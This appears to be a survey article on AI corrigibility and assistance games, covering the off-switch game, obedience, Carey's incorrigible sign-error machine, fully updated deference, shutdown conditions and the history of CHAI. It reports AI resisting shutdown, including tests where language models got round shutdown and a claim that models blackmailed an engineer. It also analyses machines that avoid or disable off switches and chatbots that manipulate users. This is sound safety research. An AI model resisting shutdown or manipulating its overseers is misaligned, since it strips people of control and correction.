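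Nate Soares and colleagues defined a *corrigible* machine in 2015, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reproduces their definition. Such a machine at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the machine tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

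Soares and colleagues tried to add a shutdown button to a machine with a given objective without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling the button and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started instead with the assistant from the previous section, which maximises the human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

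### The value of waiting

The off-switch game centres on a single decision. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen could throw out an old packet of tea. Let U be the value of this to the woman, positive if the tea is stale and negative if she was saving it. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, and then she either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

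If she always makes the better choice, waiting earns the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Without her, the assistant could only compare the average of U with 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

The advantage of waiting is never negative, because the larger of U and 0 is always at least as good as either one. It is zero only if the assistant is already sure that the action is not harmful, or sure that it is not beneficial, because then her decision could not improve on the assistant's. If the assistant gives some probability to both a good and a bad result, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching itself off, even when it is highly confident that the action is good.

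To illustrate the size of this gain, suppose the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so that acting at once is worth 1. With a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16% chance that U is negative, and the average loss when it is negative is about 0.53. Waiting avoids that loss, so it gains 0.16 × 0.53, or about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 2, losses are more likely and larger, and the gain is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain is only 0.004.

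In the deployment phase of the apprenticeship game, the assistant would learn nothing more about the reward, so it could act on the average θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that an off switch changes this, because the human's decision to press it is evidence about U.

However, the woman's decision has to depend on U. If the assistant models her as part of the environment, with a fixed probability p of letting it go ahead, waiting is worth p times the average of U. The assistant can always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off, so it has no reason to preserve its off switch.

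### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. Offering the child a prominent off switch would be reckless, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. They prove that a machine that is certain of U has a reason to prefer its own decision unless the human is perfectly rational.

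For a simple calculation, suppose that the woman makes the wrong choice with probability ε, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E[\max(U,0)] + \varepsilon\,E[\min(U,0)]$$

With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the expected value of waiting is 1.083 − 1.167ε. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, so waiting is worse when her error rate, ε, exceeds about 7%. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, the limit is about 22%.

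A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because it makes her as likely to miss a disaster as a trifle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use Boltzmann rationality, under which she lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta U}}$$

Their paper defines β the other way up, but here a higher β still means a more reliable person. With a normal belief whose mean μ is positive and whose standard deviation is σ, waiting is better than acting exactly when

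$$\beta > \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

This condition follows from comparing a benefit of size u with a harm of the same size. The assistant's odds that the action is beneficial are e<sup>2μu/σ²</sup> to 1, and the human's odds of choosing correctly are e<sup>βu</sup> to 1. The assistant should defer if the human's odds are better than its own.

| Standard deviation (mean 1) | Gain from waiting for a perfect human | Highest fixed error rate at which waiting pays | β above which waiting pays |
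|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% | 0.5 |

With a standard deviation of 1 and β at the threshold of 2, the woman chooses wrongly 16% of the time, as often as an assistant that always acted would. The assistant can accept this rate, which is more than twice the limit when her error rate was fixed, because most of her mistakes now occur when little is at stake.

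Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't require the human to be Boltzmann-rational. Let C be the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess, and let π′ be the rate at which her probability of letting it act rises with U. For a normal belief, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The term |μ|P(C) is the expected loss from her interventions if they were unrelated to U. This is weighed against σ²E[π′(U)], the benefit of her judgment, which is greater when the assistant is more uncertain and when her decisions respond more strongly to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a normal belief and a Boltzmann human as unrealistic, and shows that for any distribution of beliefs and errors, the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

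Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of making the assistant more uncertain in a version of the game where it receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. Excess uncertainty made the assistant more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, because it made too little use of the signal. Value was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. The loss was steeper when the assistant had more actions to choose from, so using excess uncertainty to make a system defer may sacrifice more value in more complex systems.

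### Disobeying an order to help the person who gave it

In the off-switch game, the assistant's belief about U is given. A real assistant would have to learn about U from the same fallible person whose orders it is deciding whether to follow. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a supervision POMDP. At each step the human orders an action, and the assistant, which does not know θ, either carries it out or does something else. The orders are its only evidence about θ.

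Suppose the woman in the kitchen orders a drink every morning. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and with β at 1 she orders the right one 73% of the time. An assistant that always obeys therefore averages 0.73 a day. Another assistant starts out considering tea and coffee equally likely to be her preference, then receives four orders for tea and one for coffee. It now puts the probability that she prefers tea at 0.95, so it makes tea on the fifth morning despite her order. As it becomes surer of her preference, its daily average approaches 1.

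Milli and colleagues call the extra reward over strict obedience the autonomy advantage. For a simplified game in which each step is independent of the last, they prove that the best assistant acts on the average θ under its current belief. They also prove that, in this game, it never does worse in expectation than an assistant that follows every order. Its policy matches strict obedience only if the human is perfectly rational. The more errors she makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the assistant takes longer to reach it because her orders are noisier evidence. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best available action.

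These results assume that the assistant's model is correct. If the woman ordered coffee on the fifth morning for a guest, and the model has no feature for guests, the assistant has overruled a sensible order. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that an assistant with missing features obeyed less than it should and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An assistant with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still reached the full autonomy advantage in the end.

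In the extreme case, the reward is a weight times a single feature. The best action is then always the one with the highest or lowest value of that feature, so at most two of the ten actions can ever look right. The assistant will treat an order for any of the other eight as a mistake. With more features, more of the orders have a possible explanation, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of too many features.

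They also recommend the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which is simpler than the full Bayesian one. It is the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, without any prior. With a generous cap on the size of the weights, an assistant that uses this estimate will follow the human's first order whenever any θ could make that order the best action. No other assistant that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to the first order. The assistant also behaves the same if the designer has misjudged β, because the error rescales all the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong β can change what the Bayesian assistant does, because that assistant weighs the orders against its prior.

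The assistant's obedience to a first order can also be used to check its model. During a trial period, the assistant obeys every order. For each one, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the action it was ordered to take. If the model is adequate, its choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant keeps obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

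### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when the assistant's own reward function is wrong. He adapted the supervision POMDP so that the programmers may have misspecified how the reward depends on θ. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Soares's corrigibility co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, supported the work.

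In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of machines, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

The fault does damage only when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of games. A loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. Even if all the other games earned the maximum of 2, they would raise the average by only 1.9, so no human strategy can make it positive.

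A shutdown button does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to respond. The faulty machine calculates that it is about to do something very valuable, so it ignores the order to stop. The human can do better if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command. She first orders the safe action, which a working machine takes, earning 1. If the machine is faulty and proceeds towards the risky outcome instead, she orders it to shut down and it earns 0. The average payoff is 0.9.

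Carey then lets the machine avoid the situation in which she can press the button. The faulty machine does so, because it knows that it is hard-coded to obey and that she might order a shutdown. The average is negative again. He considers several ways to repair this:

- The designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down. But then working machines shut down too, and the human gets nothing from any of them.
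- They could use utility indifference, an earlier proposal in which a machine that shuts down receives as much reward as it expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's parts, the machine avoids it.
- They could adjust the compensation continually so that the machine is always exactly indifferent. But then its objective does not determine what it will do. If it breaks every tie by deferring to the human, it defers whenever shutdown is possible, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

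The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli still hold, since they assume that the assistant's model is correct. Carey's faulty machine is uncertain about θ but completely certain about the formula that contains it. If the machine allows for a 1% chance that the human gives a random order, which is the most that Carey considers, a prior probability of about 0.5% that the formula has the wrong sign would make it obey her order to take the safe action. Such a small doubt is enough because she would almost never give that order if the machine's formula were correct, but would be expected to give it if the sign were wrong.

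But the designers would have had to anticipate that particular error. Carey argues that a machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real designers will use approximations, which can contain errors. He gives an example in which the trial period of Milli and colleagues fails. Suppose a machine's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the machine always performs the bad one when it acts by itself. During the trial it predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

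Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or bypass it. He thinks such a system could be described within an assistance game, but he doesn't describe one. His numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often such faults would occur. They do show that uncertainty about the reward can't replace a working off switch when the error lies outside what the machine is uncertain about.

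### Fully updated deference

An assistant may also stop deferring because it has learned enough. MIRI raised this objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an attempt to persuade Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, that its approach to safety would not work.

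The assistant has reason to defer to the human because she knows something about its objective that it does not. But this also gives it a reason to study her until it has learned whatever it can, and then to continue without her. In the table above, as the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the fixed error rate that the assistant can accept falls from 22% to 0.4%. Deference ends once the assistant no longer expects her decisions to be better than its own, even if it is still uncertain.

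Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem in the conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, the assistant may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide whether to act.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what the assistant has learned. If it has correctly learned the human's reward, its refusal to defer may protect her from her own mistakes, as with the toddler in the car. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues add that even an assistant that knows her reward exactly has a reason to let her switch it off, because she may know a fact about the world that it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines the case where the players have private information.

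The objection is much stronger if the assistant can finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines a machine that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. If the colour is all it is unsure about, no evidence will lead it to doubt that it should make paperclips. Carey's faulty machine is in the same position from the start.

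The reply therefore works only if the assistant's prior gives some probability to the true reward and its model of the human lets it identify that reward from the evidence. Neither side has shown how likely this is for a real system. The objection does show that uncertainty is a temporary safeguard, which protects people while the assistant is learning. But people most need to be able to switch off an assistant that has become confident in the wrong reward.

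### Conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt separate the requirements for safe shutdown. In their example, a chatbot can influence whether its user asks it to stop, and might open a new window and continue when she does. *Obedience* means that the system shuts down whenever she asks. *Vigilance* means that she asks whenever continuing would be worse for her in expectation. *Caution* means that shutting the system down would leave her no worse off than the neutral level of zero. Caution rules out a system that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

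A system is *shutdown instructable* if it obeys, ensures the human's vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system has a non-negative expected value for the human. They contrast it with a *shutdown aligned* system, which shuts down whenever it should, though not necessarily because the human asked. One chatbot in their example manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she says, but it still shuts down at the right times because it works out what she really values. If her values changed and she simply wanted it to obey, it would harm her. An obedient system that preserved her vigilance would remain under her control.

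An assistance game is meant to achieve shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt show that an optimal assistant achieves it under four conditions: it can infer the human's values from what it has observed, it controls whether it shuts down, she never requests shutdown unnecessarily, and it knows everything she has observed except her values. To follow her instructions as well, a shutdown-aligned assistant must be cautious, must not always shut down, and must reliably bring about shutdown when it chooses to. It must also be uncertain enough to give some probability to shutdown being the better option whenever she requests shutdown or has failed to be vigilant. Carey's faulty machine fails this last requirement because it gives that possibility no probability.

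They conclude that earlier methods make a system shutdown instructable only under strong assumptions. Their own algorithm maximises reward subject to constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution, so by construction it succeeds whenever a suitable policy exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, which the designers did not know in the first place. The paper suggests approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

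In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add the learning that the original result left out. They criticise the 2017 game-theoretic analysis for representing an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. In their version, the human first sends the assistant comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these to estimate her utility, with some uncertainty, and then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one, or defer to her.

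If the human is fully rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes errors, the assistant has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain of her utility, and even then it may not, depending on the size of her errors and of its uncertainty. If communicating with her lowers utility, an assistant with no uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

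Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it used only a single best estimate of the human's utility, it never deferred. Three methods that kept a measure of uncertainty made similar decisions. The simulations mainly illustrate the theorem, but they show that the choice of learning method can remove the incentive to defer even when the data leave much uncertainty. In this model, the human and the assistant also start with the same prior, which Benavoli and colleagues say is unlikely in real applications.

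### Preferences with gaps

The assistant may misjudge how reliable the human is if it forces her to answer questions that have no answer for her. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone whose preferences are incomplete, meaning that she cannot rank some pairs of options. If she has to choose between two such options, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes she can rank everything will interpret the reversal as an error, and will then have less reason to defer to her. They propose that the assistant should let her say that two options are incomparable.

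Giving a machine incomplete preferences is another way to deal with shutdown. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a machine that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and a machine with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. A useful machine will often have one of these preferences. But the problem does not arise if the machine has no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later.

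Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train machines that have preferences only between histories of the same length and choose at random between different lengths. In small grid worlds where a machine collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game, the training produced behaviour close to what was intended. For any given length of game, the machines collected nearly as many coins as possible.

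Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the machine presses a button. An ordinary learner presses it and collects both coins. The trained machine is indifferent to the length of the game, so it often leaves the button alone, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins.

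Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority instead. The assistant would prefer shutting down if the human says "shut down" and staying on if she says "don't shut down", and no amount of success at its task could outweigh this preference. In Carey's example, a large reward for shutting down made every machine shut down, but this preference depends on the instruction, so the assistant can keep working until it is told to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data.

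### The dispute in 2026

Thorstad questions whether arguments that machines are hard to shut down apply to the cases that matter most, in which a machine is about to cause an existential catastrophe and someone tells it to stop. Thornley's theorem concerns what a machine prefers before anyone has made a request, and a request can change that preference. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and a machine that treats it as evidence may prefer to shut down. He credits this point to work on assistance games.

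Thorstad says that anyone defending the claim that shutdown would be difficult in such a case would have to argue that machines will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Carey's sign error is an example of such confusion. It shows that a machine can ignore an emphatic request, but it is no evidence that advanced machines are likely to have such a fault. Thorstad also leaves open how likely this is, since he challenges the support for a premise and does not claim to have shown that machines will comply.

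To test how language models respond to shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

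Thorstad notes that these tests involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. However, Benavoli and colleagues point out that in the original experiment, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it came from the user.

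The experiment does not directly test the off-switch game, because it did not measure the models' estimates of the value of continuing or of the reliability of the person giving the instruction. Clearer instructions may have changed a model's estimate of what the user wanted, as the theory would predict, or may only have given it a more explicit rule to follow.

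## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and its research programme

Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, with his three advisers, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. That August, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Much of the later work on assistance games comes from people who worked or studied there.

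### Founding and funding

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced on 29 August that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, had awarded it $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists Russell's partners as Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Russell already had about $2.1 million from other funders, but little of it was available, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money.

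Besides assistance games, the possible research topics included learning values from text and video, objectives that depend on loosely defined terms such as "health" and "death", the inconsistency of human values, and trade-offs between people.

Open Philanthropy wanted to build a field as much as to get particular results. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to move into AI safety. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks than Russell. It also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

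Good Ventures later gave the centre $200,000 for students and postdocs (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*) and $11,955,246 for a five-year renewal (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). Open Philanthropy also supported the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate body that hires staff and buys equipment for it. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative $705,000 for researchers and other support, $1,126,160 mainly for a computing cluster, and $500,000 for interns (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI internships*).

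These six grants total just over $20 million. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had estimated the centre could eventually spend.

### Three principles

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell explained the programme to general readers and proposed three principles for the design of machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
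2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate evidence of what they are.

Preferences here cover everything people care about in how the future turns out. The assistance game expresses the principles mathematically for the case of one person.

The first principle rules out a machine with interests of its own, such as one that learns that people like coffee and then fetches some for itself, or one that values staying switched on for its own sake. A small change to the off-switch game shows why the word "only" matters. In the earlier example with a mean and standard deviation of 1, waiting for a perfectly rational human gained the assistant 0.08, and there was a 16% chance that she would stop it. If the assistant also receives a private bonus whenever it stays on, waiting loses it 16% of that bonus on average, so it does better to ignore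 her once the bonus is above about 0.5.

The second principle rules out what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people state an objective and the machine treats it as complete and correct. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian science site ERR Novaator, he admits that he missed the flaw in this model when he and Peter Norvig wrote the first edition of their AI textbook in the 1990s, although the book already included the vacuum robot example.

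In an interview covered by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said the standard model worked well in the laboratory, where a robot might do little more than drive to the lift, greet a visitor and bring him back, so people could foresee most of the consequences. It fails when a machine has far more options and its mistakes can do serious harm. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food, drink and family.

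The third principle rules out a machine that relies on a fixed theory of what is good for people, whether its own or its designers'. The machine treats even a written objective as evidence of what its writer wanted. Behaviour includes speech, orders and pressing the off switch. It is only evidence of what people prefer, though. A tea drinker who absent-mindedly walks to the coffee machine still prefers tea.

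The second principle would do little good without the third, because a machine that expected to learn nothing from a person would have no reason to wait for her. But the third principle leaves open how to infer preferences from behaviour, which much of the later research addresses. Critics have also questioned whether preferences are the right target.

The game also leaves out conflicts between people's preferences. Vael Gates, one of the centre's doctoral students, studied these with Dragan, Griffiths and Anant Sahai. The centre's *Our People* describes their study, in which participants had to mediate between several parties who wanted different things. The researchers hoped to establish what people consider fair, as a standard for judging future machines. Russell told ERR Novaator that when a machine is unsure, it should follow the interests of all humanity and not only those of its user.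 Doing so would still require some way of combining those interests.

### What "provably beneficial" claims

Russell aims for AI that is "provably beneficial". According to expanding.mind's outline of his book *Human Compatible*, machines are beneficial when their actions achieve our objectives and not their own. "Provably" means a theorem connects the machine's design to that result. If the theorem's assumptions about the person, the machine and the world hold, the person can expect to be at least as well off with the machine as without it.

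A simple theorem about the assistance game is that, if the assistant has the option of doing nothing, the best pair of policies is worth at least as much to the human, on average, as the best she could do alone.

In the kitchen, a tea drinker on her own earns 1 by stepping left to the kettle. If she and the assistant both understand a step left to mean tea, the assistant switches on the kettle in the next round, which adds 0.9 after discounting, for a total of 1.9. But if the assistant thinks a step left means coffee, it switches on the wrong machine and the total falls to 1 − 1.8, or −0.8. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because the two are not playing an optimal pair of policies.

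The theorem does not require the machine to know exactly what people want. An assistant that is 73% sure its user wants tea has good reason to switch on the kettle. Russell said in the interview covered by InternetUA that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.

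He also said in a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, that companies developing superintelligence must prove that it is safe and benefits people. He conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI, but fairly easy for an aeroplane. In September, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he described the requirement as a barrier across a track, which a company may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties.

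The existing theorems are far from meeting that demand. They concern players whose rewards and reasoning the researcher has specified in full, and nobody can do this for a person or a large neural network. Russell also does not rely on uncertainty alone. He told ERR Novaator that AI agents need a universal off switch, based on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. This proposal is closer to Carey's separate shutdown module than to the off-switch game.

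### How the programme developed

The 2016 definition assumed that both players see the whole state of the world, and its solution assumed that they could coordinate perfectly in advance. Much of the later work drops one of these assumptions or tries to make the game easier to solve.

The first papers explained what the game implied for human control. According to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell released the first version of the off-switch paper on 24 November 2016. Smitha Milli led the work on obedience in 2017.

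Also in 2017, Jaime Fisac, Gates, Dragan, Griffiths and others used models from cognitive science to make the human more realistic. They assumed a *pedagogic* human, who chooses her actions partly to inform the assistant, and a *pragmatic* assistant, which takes this into account when interpreting them. In 2018, Dhruv Malik and Malayandi Palaniappan led work on a faster way to solve the game. In 2020, Rohin Shah led a comparison between assistance and methods that learn a reward and then act on it.

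Another strand concerns machines that ask a mentor for help instead of learning from mistakes that can't be undone. Michael Cohen began working on this with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in about 2020, before joining the centre, and Ben Plaut and Russell took up the question in 2024. That year, Scott Emmons, Andrew Garber, Russell and others also studied games in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation.

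The most recent work is on learning to play. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, with Dragan, Russell and others, trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft. The 2026 algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues apply to a game that differs from the original 2016 game in two ways. It is more realistic because the human's preference can change from round to round, as long as the changes don't depend on how the players act. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which gives it evidence it never had in the original.

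### The centre in 2026

Russell was still the centre's director in November 2026, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. Mark Nitzberg is its executive director. Selman, Wellman and Singh Baveja are still listed as faculty, as is Griffiths, who has moved to Princeton.

The centre's researchers now work on a wide range of topics. Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and Khanh Nguyen works on machines that ask questions when they are unsure. Jonathan Stray designs recommender systems for news, Brian Judge studies the governance of AI, and Cohen has helped design regulation meant to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction. None of the profiles of the centre's thirteen researchers and research fellows mentions assistance games by name, but this is weak evidence that work on them has declined, because some of the centre's profiles are years out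 of date. One still describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) planned its tenth annual workshop for June, with about 250 people. The agenda was also broad, and the call for posters listed 15 areas, including interpretability, formal verification and AI governance. Assistance games shared an area with human–AI collaboration, while "provably beneficial AI" and "value alignment" each had their own.

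Assistance games are therefore a small part of what the centre does, but work on them continues. All five researchers behind the 2026 learning algorithms, including Russell, are at Berkeley. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of research in this area, names Russell, Dragan and three researchers from elsewhere.

Former members have taken the idea furthest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. One of the eight papers the group lists for 2025 is *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, and most of the others are about the safety, evaluation and governance of existing models. Fisac went to Princeton, where he planned to study how machines can use models of human cognition to interact safely with people.

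Others joined AI companies. Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner went to Google DeepMind, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins to OpenAI, and Milli to Meta. Adam Gleave founded the research organisation FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy hoped to draw people into the field, and this seems to have happened. It is harder to show that assistance games influenced their later work, since most now work on other problems.

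### The objection that AI took another path

Companies built today's leading language models without assistance games. They train a neural network to predict human text and then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward estimated from people's judgments of the model's outputs. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose wrote that Russell's agenda was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning" and cited Shah and Turner in support.

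Turner did think so, with moderate confidence, but Shah said he did not. Shah separated the question of what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games address the first question and deep learning the second, so researchers can combine them, as he and his colleagues had done. He considered the second question more urgent, however, and had largely moved on to it. He also thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT had turned out much like the assistants the theory recommends, though he doubted that the theory had much to do with it. Belrose's later version, *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, makes the milder claim that assistance games "have not been significantly integrated into modern deep learning systems".

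Russell told ERR Novaator that language models are in fashion now, as expert systems were in the mid-1980s. Some researchers kept working on neural networks then, and without their work there would be no language models today. He thinks that older approaches to AI may yet prove to be the right direction, and that universities are the place to pursue them while companies concentrate on their next product.

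Russell was more critical of current methods in November 2026, when he said in the Hindustan Times piece *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that the field "started just imitating human beings" around 2020. The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so he expects machines that imitate them to acquire the same objectives. Such machines would violate his first principle for the same reason as the machine that wanted coffee for itself. His argument answers the objection, though he was not defending assistance games when he made it. If he is right, the success of other methods makes the problem the programme addresses more pressing.

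His evidence was that models in tests had blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off. He said we "know for a fact" that such models have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, however, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which is hard to reconcile with a very strong instinct. Even if imitation is as dangerous as Russell believes, someone would still have to show that training on assistance games can produce systems as capable as the ones companies already sell.

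## Humans who teach and assistants that expect to be taught, 2017 onwards

In the grid experiment of 2016, the simulated human took roundabout paths to teach the assistant, but the assistant treated every path as an expert's. If it had known that she was teaching, it could have learned more from the same path, and she could have taught it with smaller hints. Her best action and the assistant's best interpretation of it therefore depend on each other.

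In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give an example in which an assistant tries to learn whether the grass is off limits by watching a person walk to her destination. It already knows that the pavement is fine. A *literal* human takes one of her best routes, so if the grass is fine, she is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. A *pedagogic* human always walks on the grass if it is fine, to show the assistant that it is.

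Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.75 that the grass is fine, and she takes the pavement. A *literal* assistant, which assumes that she is literal, calculates

$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1} = 0.6$$

When the human keeps to the pavement, a literal assistant still thinks that the grass is probably fine, which is wrong, and walking on the grass would only make matters worse. A *pragmatic* assistant assumes that she is pedagogic, so it reasons that she would have walked on the grass if she could, and concludes that it is off limits. She can therefore warn a pragmatic assistant off the grass by keeping to the pavement.

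### How people teach

Psychologists had already studied this kind of mutual reasoning between people. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who picks examples d to convey an idea h, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

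The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right idea, and α sets how strong this preference is. Each equation depends on the other's result, so a solution must be a fixed point, a pair of policies that no longer changes when each party adjusts to the other.

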